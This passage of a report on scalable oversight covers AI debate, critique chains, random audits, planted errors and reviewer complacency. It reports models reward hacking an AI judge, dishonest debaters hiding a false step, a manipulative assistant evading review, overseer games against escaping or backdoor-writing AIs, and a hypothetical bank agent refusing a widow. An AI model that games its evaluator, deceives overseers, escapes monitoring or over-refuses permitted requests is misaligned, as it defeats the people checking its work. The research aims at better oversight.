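For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. It also counts bits rather than time, and some yes-or-no questions take a long time to answer. For example, checking whether a library behaves as documented could take an hour.

### Arguments with a flaw that no one can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of them false, and neither side can tell which. This problem came up in their actual debates.

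Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. An opponent who has to guess which step is false has a 1% chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the judge checks a sound step and the dishonest debater wins. More time would not help the judge much unless she could check every step herself.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, the opponent instead gives a probability for each step, and the debater making the argument must show that one of those probabilities is wrong. In the example, the opponent could put every step at 99%. If the dishonest debater can't find the false step either, it can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, and it loses.

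Some correct arguments also lose under the new protocol. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, slight doubt about each step adds up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The protocol works for true claims only if the debater can find an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities. For code, that might mean supplying many overlapping tests, so that no single one is essential. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove what the protocol can do under their assumptions, but they do not test it on human judges.

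### Debate in experiments

Experiments with human judges often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories the judge could not read, human debaters (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| The same stories, GPT-4 debaters (2023) | 80% | 78% |
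| Claims about COVID-19 (2025) | 60% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology (2026) | 49% | 58% |

The first two rows come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The debaters had read a short story and could show the judge brief quotations from it. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate had no detectable advantage, partly because GPT-4 argued poorly and was bad at lying as a consultant.

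Earlier experiments on the same kind of question found no benefit from short debates, even with human debaters. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their different result to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger knowledge gap between debaters and judge.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges read only about 11% less in a debate than in a consultancy. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the characters per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. The paper describes debates as 68% as long, which matches the number of rounds (2.7 against 4.0), but debaters wrote more in each round. A debate was about an eighth as long as the story, which averaged 27,700 characters. Judges who read debates were right 84% of the time, and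 the best achievable score was probably about 92%.

Some judges stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Each extra round slightly reduced a judge's score, to represent the value of her time.

The COVID-19 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debate and fell slightly after consultancy. The last row comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 507 people across five experiments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in at most 600 words, which take about three minutes to read.

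Judges' accuracy in the main debate experiment rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. These percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. The improvement is real, but with so few judges, the final accuracy is not clearly better than a coin flip. Taking a majority vote among several judges raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%, but each verdict took several people's time. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

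On the same questions, five commercial AI models that had not been given false beliefs were right between 85% and 93% of the time before seeing any debate. A person who trusted one of them would have done far better by asking it for the answer. The case for debate therefore rests on situations where people can't trust the AI to answer honestly. Consultancy is an extreme example, since an ordinary adviser would not be wrong half the time.

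Debate is less reliable when an AI is the judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In the earlier studies they review, debate tended to help AI judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Otherwise, it often failed to beat the judge's own answer.

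A critic may help more during training than with single verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic; with it, the peak was 74.7% and lasted much longer. Training that graded solutions against the correct answers reached 77.3%.

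The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward length. Its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words or fewer. A similar limit would spare human judges some reading, though it could exclude an explanation they need. No people judged these debates. Irving and colleagues had suggested from the start that people could judge some debates and train a model to predict their verdicts on the rest. That would save most of the human time, but most verdicts would then depend on an automated evaluator that debaters could learn to fool.

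### Checking the parts

People can also divide a large item into pieces small enough to check. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train AI assistants on narrow evaluation jobs, such as checking the arithmetic in a report, and then use the assistants' findings to judge the whole report. Those judgements train a more capable system, which can help with harder evaluations. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of this process.

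The method saves a great deal of time when a person can read in two minutes a finding that would have taken her an hour to reach. But the findings have to add up to a correct judgement of the whole. Suppose one part of a payments system calculates refunds in pence, while the part that sends the money expects pounds, so customers receive 100 times what they are owed. Each part matches its own description and passes its own tests, so two reviewers who each see only one part would reasonably approve it.

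A reviewer who spends five minutes on each check could cover 20 parts in 100 minutes, but covering all 190 pairs of those parts would take nearly 16 hours and could still miss a fault that involves three parts. Checking only the pairs that exchange data would be quicker if someone has a complete list of them.

Trębacz and colleagues saw a version of this problem in AI reviewers. Those that received only the changed lines of code often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the program. The manipulative gardening assistant in Xu and colleagues' experiment escaped detection in a similar way. Debate has an advantage here because the opponent can examine the whole item and point to the mismatch between two parts. In Xu and colleagues' trial, splitting up the questions lowered overall accuracy, whether or not it saved time.

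### Checking the checkers

When a critique is itself hard to judge, a second critic can criticise it, and a person can judge the exchange. Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, 2025) tested whether the work gets easier at each level and timed it. Thirty-two graduates worked on multiple-choice questions, 64 for each task. Some answered the questions directly. Others critiqued two people's answers, choosing an option and giving reasons. A third group also saw two of those critiques before choosing.

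| Task | Answering directly | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49%, 18.4 min | 58%, 17.0 min | 61%, 15.8 min |
| School mathematics | 66%, 14.6 min | 83%, 14.6 min | 91%, 15.5 min |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 17.8 min | 79%, 13.9 min | 84%, 10.3 min |
| Figure puzzles | 65%, 16.7 min | 75%, 16.0 min | 80%, 15.0 min |
| Civil service exam | 70%, 16.3 min | 84%, 15.5 min | 86%, 12.6 min |

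Accuracy rose on every task. The last person spent over 40% less time on Chinese reading but slightly more on mathematics, where only accuracy improved.

These times don't include the time spent writing the earlier answers and critiques. For one mathematics question, two answers, two critiques and a final judgement took about 74 minutes in total. Five people answering independently would have needed 73 minutes, and their majority vote was right 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the chain of critiques. On the civil service questions, the majority vote was right 84% of the time and the chain of critiques 86%, a difference of one or two questions.

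The method would save human time if AI systems wrote everything except the final judgement. Wen and colleagues tried this with Qwen models on questions the participants found hard. On an English test for language students, people answering alone were right 34% of the time. When they judged critiques by the smaller model, they were right 67% of the time and took 18 minutes per question instead of 22. But the AI chose the right answer in 62% of its critiques. For every 100 questions, people would spend about 30 hours to get five or six more right than by accepting the AI's choices. At the next level up, they did no better than the AI.

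Longer chains raise the question of how reliable each link is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They treat each link as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to escape oversight. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, and the overseer wins with probability

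$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating at that game and $E_H$ is the opponent's. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating at a particular game also depends on its general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that the rating is flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

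A chain succeeds only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the links' chances. Adding links makes each step easier but creates more places to fail. Suppose the system being overseen is 400 points stronger than the overseer in general ability, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage against an equal. If game ratings rise point for point with general ability, one link succeeds 50% of the time, two links 58% and four links 52%. If the game favours neither side, one link is best, but it succeeds only 9% of the time.

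Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games and used the results to estimate success against a system 400 points stronger.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
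| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is barely above chance, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates. The paper notes that this was the highest success rate among the games, but random play almost never wins the others.

The low figure for Backdoor Code is also hard to apply to real reviews. Stronger models won more often because they produced more backdoors that worked, not because they hid the backdoors better, and many of them would have been obvious to a person. Real attacks can be harder to spot because they spread across several files. All the overseers were AI models, so the study doesn't estimate how much human time a chain would need. In principle, people would oversee only the first link, but they would then depend on later links whose failures they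 might never see.

### Rules written in advance

People can also write rules, scoring guides or test cases for machines to apply before any items arrive for review. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model uses them to revise its own answers and to choose the less harmful of two answers. Those choices are then used to train the model, in place of human labels for harmful answers. Developers who use OpenAI's code reviewer can do something similar on a smaller scale by writing instructions for each repository about which faults deserve a comment.

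Having experts write rules for an automated evaluator can take very little human time per item. If they spend 40 hours on the rules and the evaluator applies them to 10,000 items a day for 100 days, that comes to about a seventh of a second per item. This works only if the experts foresee the cases that matter and the evaluator applies the rules as they intended.

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes open-source software for testing AI agents. Experts choose the goals, the scoring rules and the kinds of judge, and the software then runs hostile conversations with the agent and scores them. Bousetouane, whose company makes the software, argues that reviewing every conversation by hand is too slow and expensive, but still wants experts to check sensitive cases. The experiments compare agents' scores across four kinds of work but do not measure how many expert hours this method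 saves.

When nobody reads individual cases, people lose the usual way of discovering that a rule is wrong. Suppose a bank tells its AI agent never to reveal a balance to anyone but the account holder. The agent refuses a widow who needs the figure to settle her husband's estate, and the evaluator marks the refusal correct. Whoever wrote the rule would probably have made an exception after reading that conversation. If one conversation in 1,000 is like this, a million conversations contain 1,000 such refusals, all marked correct.

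A machine may also fail to follow a sound rule, as several LLM judges did in Baig and colleagues' study of safety proposals. The researchers could detect this because experts had scored the same proposals one by one.

An AI system that trains against a fixed set of rules can also learn to satisfy the evaluator without serving the rules' purpose. In Kenton and colleagues' training run without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The researchers could detect the fall because every mathematics problem had a known answer. Without an answer key, someone would have had to read the solutions to notice it.

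## Random audits and planted errors

Most work has no answer key like the one in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, so people have to make a small one by reviewing a random sample of items, chosen regardless of the evaluator's verdict.

Reading flagged items can't replace checking the passed ones. In the opening example, a team that read every flag for a year would know exactly how many were false alarms, but its records would look the same whether the evaluator passed ten bad items a day or 500.

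Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how often labels that a flagging rule left unflagged differed from human coding. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and a hypothetical rule sent any label with a score below 0.99 to a person. With the default prompt, the rule flagged 36% of the labels, and 16% of the unflagged ones differed from the human coding. With a prompt that asked the model to reason first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, but 31% of the unflagged labels differed. A manager who saw only the flags would have thought that the labels had improved. The scoring method may explain much of the drop in flags, because it could pick up a probability from before the model had settled on its answer.

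Comparing evaluators with each other would not have revealed the problem either. Eight set-ups of the same model gave identical labels to 908 questions, and 191 of those labels differed from the human coding. (Some questions fit more than one topic, so the coders were not always right.)

### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of all items is bad, the chance that *n* random items are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

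$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no errors in *n* random items, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Random items, all clean | Error rate still plausible | Errors this allows in 100,000 items | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
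| 30 | 10% | 10,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2,500 hours |

If one item in 1,000 were bad, a sample of 300 would still come back clean 74% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take one reviewer more than 300 working days. If she finds one error, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if she finds two, it becomes 6.3.

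The bound assumes that reviewers recognise every bad item they read. If they catch only a share *h*, the bound becomes 3/(*hn*). Volunteers who searched for rare targets caught about 70% of them, and at that rate, finding no errors in 300 items is consistent with an error rate as high as 1.4%. The bound no longer applies after an update to the AI system or the evaluator, because the sample came from the earlier version.

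Random audits work well for finding faults that recur. In the earlier example, 10,000 items contained 100 confident errors, all on one unfamiliar kind of item. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of them and have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Finding three errors on the same kind of item would give the team good reason to review more items of that kind.

Random audits are almost useless for catching a single disastrous fault. If one item in 100,000 contains a backdoor, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it, and the team would have to read 50,000 items to raise that chance to 50%. Faults that rare need a targeted search, or limits on the damage that any one item can do.

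### Correcting a judge's score

A random sample can also correct an evaluator's overall score. Suppose an LLM judge passes 92% of 10,000 items, and people then check a random 400 of them.

| | People pass it | People fail it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 340 | 28 | 368 |
| Judge fails it | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The judge was too lenient on 28 items and too strict on 8, so it overstated the pass rate by 20 items in 400, or 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is the judge's average on all items plus the average of "human minus judge" on the sample. With *J* and *H* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this is

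$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}}(H_i-J_i)=0.92-0.05=0.87$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Its 95% margin of error here is 2.9 points. The 400 human verdicts alone would also give an estimate of 87%, with a margin of 3.3 points. The judge narrows the margin because reviewers disagreed with it on 36 items, fewer than the 52 they marked as failures, so the corrections vary less than the verdicts. The improvement is small, since 400 reviews with the judge give about the same precision as 500 without it.

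Giving the judge less weight improves the estimate slightly. The formula then adds to the human average only a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on all items and its average on the sample. At the best fraction, about 0.65 in this example, the margin of error falls to 2.8 points, and the 400 reviews give the same precision as about 560 reviews without the judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many items the judge scores. In their experiments the saving was usually smaller, and it exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The judge in the example agrees with people on 91% of items, which makes it more accurate than the system, which gets 87%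 right, but it saves only about 28% of the labels.

The limit matters most for new systems, which may be better than any available judge. Suppose a new model correctly answers every yes-or-no question the judge gets right and some the judge gets wrong. The judge would mark those additional correct answers wrong. A more accurate model of this kind would have more correct answers marked wrong, so the judge would rank such models in reverse order of accuracy.

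High agreement with people does not rule out a large bias. Dorner and colleagues calculate that an automated judge that agrees with people on 91% of items can overstate or understate a pass rate by as much as 9 percentage points. Its scores alone can reliably rank two systems only if their true pass rates differ by more than 18 points.

In the table, the judge passed 28 of the 52 items that people failed. Missing more than half of the bad items is a worse problem than the 5-point bias, and nobody would have suspected it from the judge's 92% pass rate or 91% agreement.

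*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) bases its correction on the judge's pass rates on good and bad items, which here are 340/348 and 28/52. A judge with those rates would pass 92% of items overall if 87% were good, so the estimate is again 87%. An organisation could apply the same two rates to next month's items without new reviews, but only if the rates hadn't changed, and checking that would require a new reviewed sample.

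### Where to put the sample

How much a judge helps depends on *R²*, the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's scores predict. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for the number of human reviews still needed. With an *R²* of 0.7, an evaluation that would need 200 human reviews without a judge needs 65 if the judge scores 2,000 items. However many items the judge scores, the evaluation still needs at least 60 human reviews, which is 200 × (1 − *R²*). In the example above, *R²* is only about 0.3.

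Automated judges usually predict human ratings better on some kinds of item than on others. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with an *R²* of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the more predictable group and 61 from the other. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. A poor split, with 150 from the more predictable group and 45 from the other, uses 195 reviews to reach the same precision.

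Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, also take account of importance and cost. Their rule gives each group reviews in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{wA}{c}}$$

where *w* is the importance of an accurate estimate for that group, *A* is the variation in human verdicts that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, and *c* is the cost of one review. A group with four times as much unexplained variation gets twice as many reviews, because each extra review in the same group adds less than the one before.

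In a real survey with 68 questions, *A* ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the hardest question needed about three times as many human answers as the easiest. Nobody knows *A* in advance, so Ye and colleagues estimate it from the answers as they arrive. In simulations, their method matched the accuracy of dividing labels evenly among questions with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On the real survey, the reduction was at most 4.5%. Kim's reductions are similarly modest, at up to 12.9% when the judge's reliability differs sharply between groups and about 2% when it differs moderately.

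An organisation that samples evenly therefore loses little, unless some groups matter much more than others. If accuracy about payments matters 100 times as much as accuracy about marketing copy, payments should get ten times as many reviews. But every group needs some reviews, even one where the judge has always agreed with people, because otherwise nobody would notice if they began to disagree.

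### How many reviews before people can step back

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how many outputs experts must evaluate before an organisation can release others unread. One model answered questions about financial reports, and a stronger one scored each answer. If the score was too low, the first model could revise its answer, up to ten attempts in all. Corrected benchmark answers were used in place of experts' judgements. The procedure approved a release rule only if there was enough evidence that fewer than 5% of the answers released under it were wrong, and it had at most a 10% chance of approving a rule that failed this standard.

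With 1,000 expert evaluations, the procedure approved nothing in 27 of 30 runs and released 2.5% of answers on average. With 5,000, it released 24.2%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Trusting the scoring model without expert evaluations led to a much higher error rate. Rules that released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 released 77% to 87% of answers, of which 5.7% to 8.2% were wrong.

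The number 5,000 partly reflects the cost of choosing among rules. Cho and Sun tested three score thresholds at once, and the two looser ones turned out to be unsafe. Because the looser thresholds released answers far more often, only about one evaluation in eight concerned answers that the strict threshold would release. Had an organisation decided beforehand to test only the strictest rule, and had that rule's true error rate been 1.2%, it would have had an 87% chance of approving the rule after about 105 evaluations. (This uses the same exact binomial test, which extends the 3/*n* bound to samples that contain some errors.)

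The gap between the true error rate and the tolerated one matters even more. In simulations with a 10% tolerance, reaching 90% automation took 600 evaluations when the true rate was 5 percentage points below the limit and 16,300 when it was 1 point below. Cho and Sun prove that the number of evaluations must grow with the inverse square of the gap, however a method chooses which outputs to send to experts. An organisation with a mediocre AI system may therefore gain more from improving it than from paying for more reviews.

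### Planted errors as a test of reviewers

All these estimates depend on reviewers noticing the errors in front of them. A manager can test this directly by planting known errors in the review stream and using the share that reviewers catch as an estimate of *h*. Planting items known to be good gives an estimate of *g*, the rate at which reviewers overturn correct verdicts.

Airports have made this routine. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener afterwards that it was fictitious. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At one European airport, screeners caught 88%, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

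That figure may overstate how well screeners find real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the doctored images, and the screeners rated 34% as unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Of the images of loose items in trays, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of the images of bags. Screeners can learn to recognise such fakes without getting better at finding weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a high score on planted threats does not guarantee a high score on real ones.

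Planted errors might also make people better at finding real ones, since reviewers tend to miss what they rarely see. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the real displays contained a T. Scattering 50 planted Ts among 250 real displays, with feedback after each planted one, raised detection in the real displays without adding false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

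The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, but did not search more of the display. Similarly, a code reviewer who keeps seeing planted password leaks may find more password leaks but no more broken refund calculations.

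The students seem to have improved mainly because targets felt more common. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* supports this explanation, since its participants found more rare targets after researchers falsely told them they had been missing some. An employer could not give reviewers false feedback for long without losing their trust.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got less encouraging results. Using volunteers and artificial images, they compared two protocols with the same total number of readings. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the remaining readings were used for images with planted targets, which made up about four in ten of the images that person saw. With planting, people found more real targets but also raised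 more false alarms, and they showed no convincing gain in their ability to tell images with targets from images without them. In the first experiment, they also took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained nothing, compared with 13.5 without planting, so the workloads were equal only in the number of images. Each experiment had seven pairs of searchers, which makes the comparison weak evidence either way, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial based on these results.

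Later studies tested the short bursts of frequent targets that Wolfe and colleagues had tried. Unlike Wolfe's volunteers, cytologists and airport screeners became better at distinguishing targets after such bursts, but the effects fade within a few dozen images. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, which measured how many cancers radiologists miss when cancers are rare, leaves open whether bursts would work in a clinic. Planting errors is therefore easier to justify as a way to measure how well reviewers catch errors than as a way to help them catch more.

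Even as a measurement, the catch rate on planted errors can mislead if the AI system's own errors are harder to see. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on errors from an independent source. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of planted bugs, but a slower second review shows that they missed 40% of the system's own. The ratio is 2, and *h* should be 0.6 instead of 0.8. Ghanem has not tested this in an experiment, but an organisation that runs both audits and planted errors would already have the data. He also advises keeping the test set secret and changing it regularly. Errors found in earlier audits would be good ones to plant because they resemble what the system produces. Someone must remove every planted error before the item goes out.

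### Dividing a review budget

The reviewer who can check 96 items a day could reasonably spend about 70% of her reviews on flagged items, 25% on a random sample of items the automated evaluator passed, and 5% on planted errors.

| Use of her time | Items a day | Items in 20 working days | What they provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged items, chosen by expected value | 67 | 1,340 | At least 206 real faults |
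| Random items from the passes | 24 | 480 | If all are clean, fewer than about 0.6% of passes are bad |
| Planted errors | 5 | 100 | Her catch rate, to within about 8 points |

If she spent all her time on flags, she would find about 295 real faults a month even by picking flags at random, roughly 89 more than she finds with her time split three ways. If the evaluator misses only ten bad items a day, the random items would turn up a bad pass only about once every two months. That would be a poor use of her time, but nobody can know how many bad items the evaluator misses without the audit. If an update caused 5% of the passes to be bad, about 470 a day, she would find roughly one every day and could raise the alarm within the week.

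The sample size can be calculated once a goal is chosen, but choosing the goal takes judgement. A limit of 0.6% still allows nearly 60 bad items a day, which may be acceptable for marketing copy but intolerable for payments. It also takes judgement to decide how many known faults to give up for a better estimate of the unknown ones, and whether the planted errors are realistic enough. The 5% for planted errors is only large enough for measurement. The experiments that improved detection planted errors in at least one item in six, and at that rate the reviewer would lose another 11 reviews a day.

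The division should also change over time. When an evaluator is new or has just been updated, half of the reviews could go to random items for the first two weeks, which would produce the same 480 random reviews in half the time. After 60 working days at the normal rate without an error, the limit would be about 0.2%, and she could move some of those reviews back to flagged items. If her catch rate on planted errors fell, it would make more sense to give her fewer items and more time for each than to plant more errors.

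## How automated checks displace human scrutiny

Planted errors measure how often a reviewer catches faults, but that rate may depend on the automated evaluator that checked the items first. If reviewers look less carefully because the evaluator has already checked the items, they cancel part of its benefit.

How much this matters depends on the kind of fault. Let $m_H$ be the share of faults that people miss when they check alone, and $m_A$ the share that the evaluator misses. Let $m'_H$ be the share of the evaluator's misses that people also miss when they know it has checked. If people act on everything it flags, adding the evaluator lets more faults through only when

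$$m_A\,m'_H > m_H$$

Suppose people working alone miss 20% of faults. With an evaluator that misses 10%, fewer faults get through even if people stop looking altogether. With an evaluator that misses half, the combination does worse than people alone only if people miss more than 40% of the faults it leaves. But if the evaluator cannot detect a certain kind of fault at all, its miss rate $m_A$ for that kind is 1, and any loss of human attention lets more of those faults through. For example, software tests don't measure whether a change was worth making, so a team whose reviewers relax once the tests pass will merge more pointless changes.

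### Less effort once a machine has checked

When an automated evaluator is usually right, people who check its verdicts rarely find errors, so they check less and miss the cases where it was wrong. Psychologists call this complacency. They also distinguish omission errors, where someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, from commission errors, where someone follows a machine's wrong instruction. A reviewer who lets through a bad item that the evaluator passed has made an omission error.

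Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. Each had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, while steering with a joystick. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six more. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

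| Events | Right responses with the aid | Right responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They still did better overall, giving about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the rest. The aid would do net harm only if the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the misses as an alarming sign about modern cockpits. That concern is reasonable for emergencies, which are rare and very serious, but it leaves out the gain on other events.

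Professionals make these errors too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites simulator studies in which pilots' error rates reached about 55%, even though they had the information they needed to catch the fault. A 2010 review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, so a reviewer with nothing else to do may be less prone to it than a programmer who approves an agent's actions while writing code.

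People may also check less because doing so is in their own interest. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a model in which a person can either make an effort that guarantees the right decision or accept the AI's advice without effort. If a right decision is worth 1 to her and the effort reduces her gain by *C*, she accepts the advice whenever its chance of being wrong is below *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.2. She checks advice that is 75% likely to be right, and all her decisions are right. She accepts advice that is 85% likely to be right, and 15% of her decisions are wrong, so a better AI has led to worse decisions. Her choice is sensible for her, since she gains 0.85 on average without the effort and 0.80 with it. Her employer loses out if an error harms it much more than it harms her.

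Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each judge 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. They were also significantly less accurate when he weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence, though the two groups' unweighted accuracy did not differ significantly.

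In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated the recruiters' accuracy from the published regressions: 72.3% with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. Recruiters who always followed the stronger AI would have scored 85%, so they lost more than ten points by overruling it. The model assumes that people who make an effort get the right answer, but these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when working unaided. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people try less hard with a better AI, but poor evidence that they should try harder. Collins also points out that the instructions said one AI made "a few" mistakes and the other "some", so the wording may have caused part of the difference.

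The loss of effort can also be small. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's probability spent about four seconds less on each statement.

### Shared responsibility

Students in Skitka's experiment made more errors when they thought the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring. This resembles social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a group than when working alone. If two people check the same item, each can expect the other to catch what she misses, and nobody can easily tell afterwards who let a fault through.

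Two independent checkers who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91%. If each became less careful and caught only 45%, the pair would do no better than one careful person. Reduced effort can cancel the benefit of a second checker in this way. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reviews an experiment in which two people monitored the same automated system in a simulated chemical plant. Together they did not cross-check significantly more of its decisions than one person working alone.

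Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued more broadly in 2004 that adding safeguards can reduce safety. A new safeguard can introduce failures of its own, as when an extra guard at a nuclear site turns out to be a thief. People may shirk because they assume someone else is watching. An organisation that feels safer may also take more risks, much as a software team with a large set of tests might release code more often and read less of it. Sagan's argument doesn't establish how often safeguards backfire, but the experiments on double checking test the claim about shirking.

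A second checker's effort seems to depend heavily on what they know about the first check. In two experiments modelled on mammography, Cymek had volunteers search images for rare targets. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when the first inspector's marks were hidden, but searched for significantly less time when they could see them. They still found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and in both experiments teams found more targets than people working alone. Each experiment had only about 60 participants.

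Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others worked after the robot had apparently inspected the boards and marked the faults. The robot marked all of the first 72 defects correctly, then missed five of the last 24. On average, students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five, and students who worked alone found 4.2.

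Both groups uncovered almost all of every board and did not rush. Cymek and colleagues infer that students in the robot group moved the viewing window over the images as thoroughly as before but thought less about what they saw. If so, a manager who logs how long reviewers spend on each item, or how far they scroll, could miss the drop in attention.

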